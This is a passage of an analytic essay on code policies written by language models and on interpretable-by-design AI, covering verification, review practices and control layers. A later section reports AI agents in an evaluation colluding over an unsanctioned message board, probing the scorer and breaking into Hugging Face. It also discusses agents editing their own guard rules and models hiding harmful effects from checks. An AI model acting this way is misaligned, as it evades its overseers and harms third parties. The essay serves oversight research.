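- **Loops.** A solver often has to write out every repetition, which becomes unmanageable on a large map. People can sometimes prove the algorithm correct instead. Textbooks prove that breadth-first search finds a shortest path on any map, for example, so a reviewer only has to check that the code implements it properly.
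- **Image processing.** Here it is hard even to state the property. "Brake when there is a pedestrian" has no exact definition in terms of pixel values.
- **Simulators.** A program that uses MPC includes a physics engine, with contact forces that appear and disappear, and often random plans as well.

Reviewers can still prove properties of the simpler code around these parts, such as that Ant's motor commands stay within their limit. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that verified programs for games and control tasks, but none of the studies described so far of policies written by language models reports a proof from a solver.

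### Measurements with models as readers

In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether people can understand policies written as programs. Researchers usually showed an example program and called it interpretable. Proper testing is expensive because the readers need to know both programming and the task, so Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 as the reader.

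One copy of GPT-4 explains the program in plain language, without using programming terms or going line by line. Another copy checks the explanation for programming terms, and a third tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's, taking the best of five attempts.

The main test used policies for the strategy game MicroRTS. Bashir and colleagues added lines of code that did not change each policy's behaviour, and measured how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

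| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by search | 94.5% | 86.6% (10 lines added) | 73.2% (23 lines added) |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% (38 lines added) | 85% (71 lines added) |

For the first set, another of the 20 policies picked at random matched 73.3% of actions, so with 23 useless lines, GPT-4's explanation was no better than a random pick from the same set. This matters for programs that grow through repeated editing, because edits leave useless code behind, such as the always-true distance check in the ball-in-cup program that Bosio and colleagues evolved.

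The score measures how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's, which isn't quite the same as understanding. In one example, the original program gave training workers priority over everything else. The rebuilt program lost that priority but behaved identically, because early in the game the player can't afford anything else. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might recognise the useless lines, but that wouldn't show that people can. Bashir and colleagues regard studies with human readers as the gold standard.

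In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested how much a program's source code helps an opponent. They collected 75 game policies written by language models, ranging from 29 to 443 lines. In one experiment, five language models each had five rounds to write programs that could beat some of these policies. The models received either only the rules of the game, a reconstruction of the policy that a language model had made from its behaviour, or the true source code. For all five models, the average win rate was lowest with only the rules and highest with the true source.

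The source therefore contains information that at least a language model can use. But weaker models gained more from it, and the advantage faded for the strongest models, which learned to beat the policies from match results alone. Part of that pattern is probably statistical, because the gain is the win rate with the source minus the win rate without it, so bad luck without the source makes the gain look bigger. The models may also have run the source code instead of working out what it does, and a model can write a program that beats a policy by exploiting one weakness it noticed.

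The reconstructions provide more direct evidence about growth. Twelve models tried to reproduce the hidden policies by watching them play and writing opponents to provoke informative behaviour. On average, they closed between 34% and 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the target. A policy's strength had almost no relation to how hard it was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.10. That is mildly encouraging, because stronger policies could have been more obscure. But Rahmani and colleagues used only the highest-rated policies for each game, which were fairly close in strength, so the result may not hold for much stronger ones.

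Neither study had people read the programs, and Hu and colleagues also leave human studies for future work. None of the other code-policy studies described so far measured what independent readers understood. The claim that people can inspect these programs therefore rests on chosen examples, language models acting as readers, and researchers' accounts of reading their own programs. Researchers could easily design a direct test that measures how accurately and quickly programmers predict the actions of policies of different sizes and find faults planted in them.

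### Reading a trained network instead

Even a program that people struggle to read may be easier to inspect than a neural network. In a common type of network, each unit works rather like a branch, outputting either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Two layers of 64 such units have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, far more than 2⁶⁸. More importantly, training doesn't group the units into named functions that a reviewer can check separately.

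Researchers have several ways to get at what a network has learned. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained with reinforcement learning, published up to 2024. Some analyse a network's internal activity or identify which inputs affect its choices. Another 34 build a readable imitation of the trained policy, most often a decision tree. A reviewer can inspect the tree like any code policy, but a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network wherever the two disagree. (Only eight of the papers express policies as programs, so the field had little experience with them before coding agents arrived.)

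Language models can recover some information directly from a network's weights. In Kundu's tests, Claude named three of four Atari games this way, but recognizing a game is much less than predicting the next action. An inspection's findings are also harder to use with a network than with a program. A developer can change a faulty condition in a program and rerun the tests, whereas a network usually needs more training, which may change its behaviour elsewhere.

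### When agents can maintain more code than people can read

If Weng is right that coding agents can maintain programs that would overwhelm a person, these programs may grow until people can no longer inspect them. If a developer rewards only a higher score, the agent has no incentive to stop adding code while a person can still follow it.

Ordinary software already has a similar problem. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), AI tools have increased the number of pull requests beyond what people can review, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have stopped having people review code. The study quotes the software company StrongDM, which instructs its coding agents that "Code must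 not be reviewed by humans."

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review rates in open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI doesn't explain all of the difference.

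Less review may not lead to more bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured how often developers at one company submitted a bug fix within a week of an earlier pull request. Bug fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written code, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so the developers were busier in general. After adjusting for this, the difference was only 0.3 points, well within what chance would produce. The paper describes this result as suggestive because the fixes may have been for different code. Bug-fix rates are also weak evidence of whether people can inspect the code, since code can work well for months without anyone understanding it. A policy with a rare but dangerous fault would lead to no bug fixes until the fault appeared.

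Developers have at least three ways to respond to the conflict. The simplest is to make the agent shorten its program, as Weng required after each new best score on Atari. The experiment with useless lines suggests that this helps. But shorter code isn't always clearer. For example, the cheetah controller with mislabelled velocities was under 35 lines long. If a task needs 70 branches, simplifying the program won't remove them. None of these studies has compared how well people understand a program before and after it is shortened.

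Reviewers could also rely on tests and read less of the program. If a policy completes 1,000 random episodes without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and it would also hold for a neural network, so it isn't a reason to prefer code. Programs do have the advantage that their functions can be tested separately. But when the same agent writes the program and its tests, one misunderstanding of the task can affect both. Huang and Xiao found that agents can also be poor judges of their own work.

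The remaining option is to use AI for the review itself. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* said that AI improved quality and speed, and they used it to understand changes and decide where to look. People most need this help with large, tangled programs, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites research in which automated reviewers were less reliable on changes that required a broader understanding of the code than on simple ones.

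AI review also means trusting another opaque model, although people can check some of its claims against the source. Hu and colleagues suggest checking that an AI-written explanation mentions only inputs that appear in the program and correctly states whether each one raises or lowers the result. This is easy for a few linear conditions, but much harder for a 400-line policy with loops and memory. Bashir and colleagues warn against using their score as a training target, because the models might then produce explanations that other models can use but people can't understand. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing AI review could learn to write programs that satisfy the reviewer but that people can't understand.

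## What follows for building AI systems to be interpretable by design

A developer who builds a system to be interpretable by design chooses a form that people can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain an opaque system afterwards. The best-known proposals for doing this differ over what has to be readable or provable. Code policies, though a natural candidate, supply only part of what these proposals require.

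### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of opaque models can't be completely accurate. A perfect explanation would do the same computation as the model, making the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

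Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offenses, that were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. CORELS looks for the rules that minimize

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

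so λ is the accuracy a developer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth keeping.

A developer could apply the same penalty to code policies. On the EvoPolicyGym tasks that need new machinery, Claude Opus 4.7's programs scored two points higher than GPT-5.5's on a 100-point scale, but had about nine more branches. With a penalty of one point per branch, GPT-5.5's programs would be the better choice. They would also beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's much smaller programs, which had 46 fewer branches but scored 95 points lower.

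Code policies suit Rudin's proposal because the readable program makes the decision itself. Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, but mainly for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. Code policies likewise do best when their observations are close to a list of facts. But her models make a single prediction, while a policy's actions change what it observes next, so a reader who understands each decision may still not foresee the result of a series of them.

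### Keeping track of what nobody understands

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture proposes building systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people can predict the limits of what those systems can do. Conjecture calls computation that works although nobody understands how "Magic". Developers would use as little of it as possible and record where and why they use it. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label code "unsafe" if it lacks the usual memory protections.

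Code policies make that record easy to keep. In the program that brakes for pedestrians, the vision network is a single function call, and the rest of the code is readable. Conjecture's proposal doesn't require code, though, because it accepts a neural network for any step as long as the network reliably does what a person's reasoning would do, without side effects.

Readable code doesn't necessarily reason as people do. Weng's Ant program compares dozens of random plans in a physics simulator before every action, which is not how people or animals walk. Conjecture also wants to keep systems within roughly human abilities, but making a program readable doesn't limit what it can do.

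Conjecture concedes that its approach is slower. It compares the choice of approach to chess, where Deep Blue needed extensive specialized human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero, a neural system. Going into 2024, Conjecture described itself as "all in" on the idea. The 2023 proposal is hard to judge because it deliberately left out most technical details.

### Programs that carry proofs

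*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would not run anything else. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that this software will not consist of neural networks, because networks look too messy to verify.

Building a verified program involves discovering a good algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. For code policies, language models already discover the algorithms and write the code. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. Proofs are mostly missing, since none of the studies of language-model-written policies described earlier reports one from a solver. Writing policies as code therefore makes it easier to prove things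 about them, but the specification and the proof still have to come from elsewhere.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that replacing a network with code would not reduce performance. They argue that networks learn well because training can calculate which small changes to the weights reduce the error, whereas a search through programs has no such guidance. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as well.

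This is true of an exact copy, but copying a network's weights into a Python file doesn't make the network easier to verify. The argument depends on a copy that is both accurate and simple, and nobody knows whether one exists for tasks such as controlling a robot hand. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, by which time it could be too late.

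They call their approach the only path to controllable AI of this kind because, if a safety property of a finite system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary might find it. This reasoning works within a formal model of the system. It doesn't show that anyone could find the proof in a reasonable time, or that the model matches the real world.

### Checking an opaque system against a readable model

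*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which an agent can stay opaque if it passes a safety check. A world model predicts the effects of what the agent does, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the agent meets the specification according to the world model.

People would then need to read the world model and the specification instead of the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this may be easier, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, though they add that this may vary by domain. The code world models described earlier, in which a language model writes the rules of a game as a program, fit this design better than a code policy made of fixed rules.

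The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe over n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed chance of completing 500 steps without an error is only 61%. Raising that chance to 99.9% would require an error rate of about two in a million.

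An ordinary code policy also has a place in this approach. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the 2024 paper by one or more of its contributors, describes a system with an advanced controller and a simple backup. The verifier only checks, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. A short, readable program would suit the backup role, where reliability matters more than a high score.

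### Objections to formal verification

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that verification is unlikely to provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because a proof applies to a simplified model of the world and not to the world itself. One of his examples is NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely, and a faulty transistor could still have stopped the software.

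Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar complaint about the three-part design. The developer still has to show that the world model matches reality, so the design moves the problem without solving it. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. A world model has to allow for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for much that couldn't. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they don't match.

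This is a good answer for a pump or a robot arm, where engineers know the range of possible outcomes, but less convincing for an agent that writes emails. Engineers could rarely prove that a message was safe to send if their model allowed for every possible human reply.

Omohundro's reply to Dickson emphasizes designing new systems so that people can verify them, which favors code over neural networks. Omohundro also accepts that replacing today's technology may involve "great hardship and loss of life".

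*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The paper calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. These definitions are so strict that the result has little bearing on a program for one task, which doesn't have to match people at everything. It is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to certify a general agent, although Tegmark and Omohundro define safety as meeting a specification, not as never making a false claim.

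Supporters of verification have changed their plans too. Dalrymple led a project at ARIA, a British research funding agency, that set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, the project's plan as of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely than before. The project has also moved £18 million from training specialized models to building verification tools. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon do the specialized models' job.

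The new plan is closer to what code policies need, because it aims to verify large amounts of AI-written software, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people still have to check carefully.

### Which tasks could become fixed programs

The code policies in this field mostly control robots, game characters or equipment. Alignment researchers worry more about general language-model agents, which receive a broad goal and decide what to do as they go. Replacing a walking robot's neural network with a program does not make those agents easier to inspect. The substitution premise therefore depends on how much of the agents' work developers could turn into fixed programs before deployment.

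A task suits a fixed program if developers can describe its inputs beforehand and test for success, and if the same situations come up often enough to justify writing and reviewing the code. Dalrymple and colleagues list several possible applications of their approach, and the table gives a rough estimate of how the work would divide in five of them.

| Task | What a fixed program could do | What would still need judgment |
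|---|---|---|
| Running a data center | Allocate computing time and enforce limits | Handling unusual requests |
| Screening DNA orders | Reject sequences that match known pathogens | Assessing unfamiliar sequences |
| Translating software from C to Rust | Convert common patterns | Restructuring unusual code |
| Helping in the home | Limit a robot's speed and force near people | Recognizing objects and interpreting requests |
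| Diagnosing disease | Check doses and known drug interactions | Weighing symptoms, notes and scans |

Translating software needs judgment, but mistakes are easier to contain than when an agent negotiates a contract. A verifier can compare the new program with the old one before anyone uses it, whereas each message in a negotiation affects the other side as soon as it arrives.

Developers can also have a program handle the common cases and a language model handle the rare ones. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 refund requests a day. A program settles 98% of them by fixed rules, and a language model handles the other 200. A small team could review 200 decisions a day but not 10,000, so the program makes human oversight practical. But the model still gets the strangest cases, where it is most likely to go wrong.

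Some tasks are hard to write as a program in advance because each step depends on the last. An agent looking for the cause of a slow website might run 50 commands, choosing each one after reading the previous result. A single program would have to anticipate every possible cause. A reviewer could approve each command separately, but that would be supervising an agent rather than inspecting a policy. In the CaP-X robot experiments, most models did better when they could write new code during the task, which a fixed program can't do.

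### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

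A fixed program could not have come up with this plan while running. It could have contacted other agents or probed the scorer only if its source code included those steps, and a reviewer could have searched the code for them. A program with no network functions could not have sent a message, as long as the system running it was secure.

But a fixed program can still carry out an attack, as computer worms do. A fixed program also couldn't have replaced these agents very well, because each step in investigating an unfamiliar computer system depends on the last.

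The incident also matters for code policies, because the model that writes one is itself an agent that runs code and tries to raise a score, much like the agents in the evaluation. It could attack its own test server while developing a harmless policy. Deploying a fixed program removes the risk that the agent will improvise once the program is in use, but developers still have to contain the agent while it writes the program.

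### If the author is opaque

People don't have to trust an opaque language model to trust a program it writes, because they can check the finished program. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the code and its proof, but not the software that checks the proof. That software can be very small, and they cite a checker for one widely used proof system that is only 300 lines of Python. A correct checker will reject any false proof, even one written to deceive. But a proof protects only against the faults that the specification covers, and most code policies currently come with neither a specification nor a proof. Their safety then depends on tests and on reviewers who may miss a fault in several hundred lines. The check also has to be repeated whenever the model revises the program.

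### Replacing the agent, surrounding it or understanding it

One position is that code should replace opaque agents wherever the task is narrow enough. The fluid-control experiments support this, since short programs beat the best neural network on most of the tasks. Once such a program is written, no neural network has to run, and a reviewer can read the rule that determines the decision.

Rudin suggests a law that would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform. That would be fairly cheap for tasks like fluid control, where writing a program cost about $12 on average. Neither version would affect general agents, because no interpretable program is equally capable.

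Another position is that code works best as a checked layer around an opaque model. The model proposes an action, and a program allows or blocks it, as the legality checker in *AutoHarness* did for board games. This could scale because a program that recognizes illegal chess moves doesn't need to play well, so it can stay the same size while the model gets stronger.

This works when a program can detect each harmful action in isolation, such as a payment over £1,000 or a connection to an unapproved server. It works less well when harmless-looking actions add up to harm. An agent could make 100 payments of £900 and move £90,000 without breaking the rule. A daily limit would prevent this, but nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. A program also can't easily determine whether a polite email is manipulative. Critics of guaranteed safe AI also worry that a very capable model could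 hide harmful effects in output that passes the check.

The third position is that researchers should concentrate on understanding neural networks, because the most capable systems will continue to be neural. Code policies also depend on networks, which write the code and often recognize objects for it. Better methods for interpreting networks would help with these code-writing models and vision systems, as well as with general agents. The shift at ARIA also shows how quickly general models can overtake a plan built around specialized ones.

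But Rudin's objection applies to this approach, because a developer with an account of a network that is right 90% of the time still doesn't know what the network will do in the remaining cases. The two kinds of research can also help each other. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that tools for studying networks will eventually extract the networks' algorithms and turn them into verified code.

For general agents, the checked layer is the most practical of the three today, since the code doesn't have to match the model's abilities. It stops only the harms that someone has thought to specify, so there is still a strong case for studying the networks too. Replacing the network with a program makes the most sense for narrow controllers, where the program may perform just as well.

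### Weng's division of labor

*Learning Beyond Gradients* proposes combining these approaches for robots. The last column of the table adds what a reviewer could examine in each part.

| Part | Job | What a reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural networks | Recognizing objects and estimating where they are | Error rates in tests |
| Rule code | Fast decisions, safety limits, memory and recovery from small failures | The source code and its tests |
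| Language-model agent | Studying failures, rewriting the code and learning from the data it produces | Each revision, before it takes effect |

The first two parts act from moment to moment, while the language model works more slowly in the background. This keeps the most opaque part out of individual decisions. A developer can also replace the vision network without changing the safety limits.

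The weak point of Weng's proposal is that the agent can rewrite its own guard rules. A safety limit offers little protection if the agent can change it in response to a failure. A safer version would follow Tegmark and Omohundro's rule for proof-checkers and put the limits where the agent can't edit them. Weng also suggests that agents could learn separately on different robots. A hundred robots might soon be running a hundred different programs, each needing its own review.

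He also leaves open how to stop the language model from becoming unstable when it trains on data from the rule code. That training would put some of what the robot has learned back into a form that people can't read.

### What inspectability costs

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for the cost of a safety measure, which gives developers a reason to skip it. For code policies, part of this tax is lost performance. On Atari, the programs had a median human-normalized score of 0.83, compared with 0.98 for the stronger version of PPO, so the shortfall is

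(0.98 − 0.83) / 0.98 ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. This is only an illustration, because the other version of PPO scored 0.80, slightly less than the programs. The cost also varies greatly between tasks. Programs scored about half as much as the best network at controlling a robot hand, but they reduced drag in a fluid channel by more than the best network did.

Suppose that a controller is worth V a year at full performance, and that using code reduces this by a share s. Suppose also that an accident would cost L, and that being able to inspect the code lowers the yearly chance of one by Δp. The code is worth using if

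s × V < Δp × L

Suppose a controller is worth £1 million a year and an accident would cost £10 million. If the 15% shortfall in score means a 15% loss in value, using code costs £150,000 a year. To justify that cost, inspection has to lower the yearly chance of an accident by more than 1.5 percentage points. If the program is too tangled for reviewers to find its faults, the developer gives up performance without making an accident much less likely.

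The developer may not pay the full cost of an accident. Rudin notes that companies that profit from opaque models often don't suffer from the models' mistakes. If the developer in this example paid only 40% of the damage, inspection would have to lower the risk by 3.75 points before the developer gained from it. With a smaller reduction, code could still be better for society but not for the developer, and a legal requirement would make the most difference in those cases.

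Developers are most likely to accept a lower score in exchange for interpretability when they are liable for accidents and only need a good-enough score, as with a building's heating. They are least likely to accept it when customers choose the highest-scoring product, as they often do with general assistants. Lower running costs may also make up for the lower score, since programs were far cheaper to run than language models in the web-game experiments.

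Dalrymple and colleagues expect the extra work their approach requires to decrease over time, because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools for each new AI system. Reuse would save less work for code policies. Two robots could use the same speed limit and proof-checker, but someone would still have to review each robot's program.
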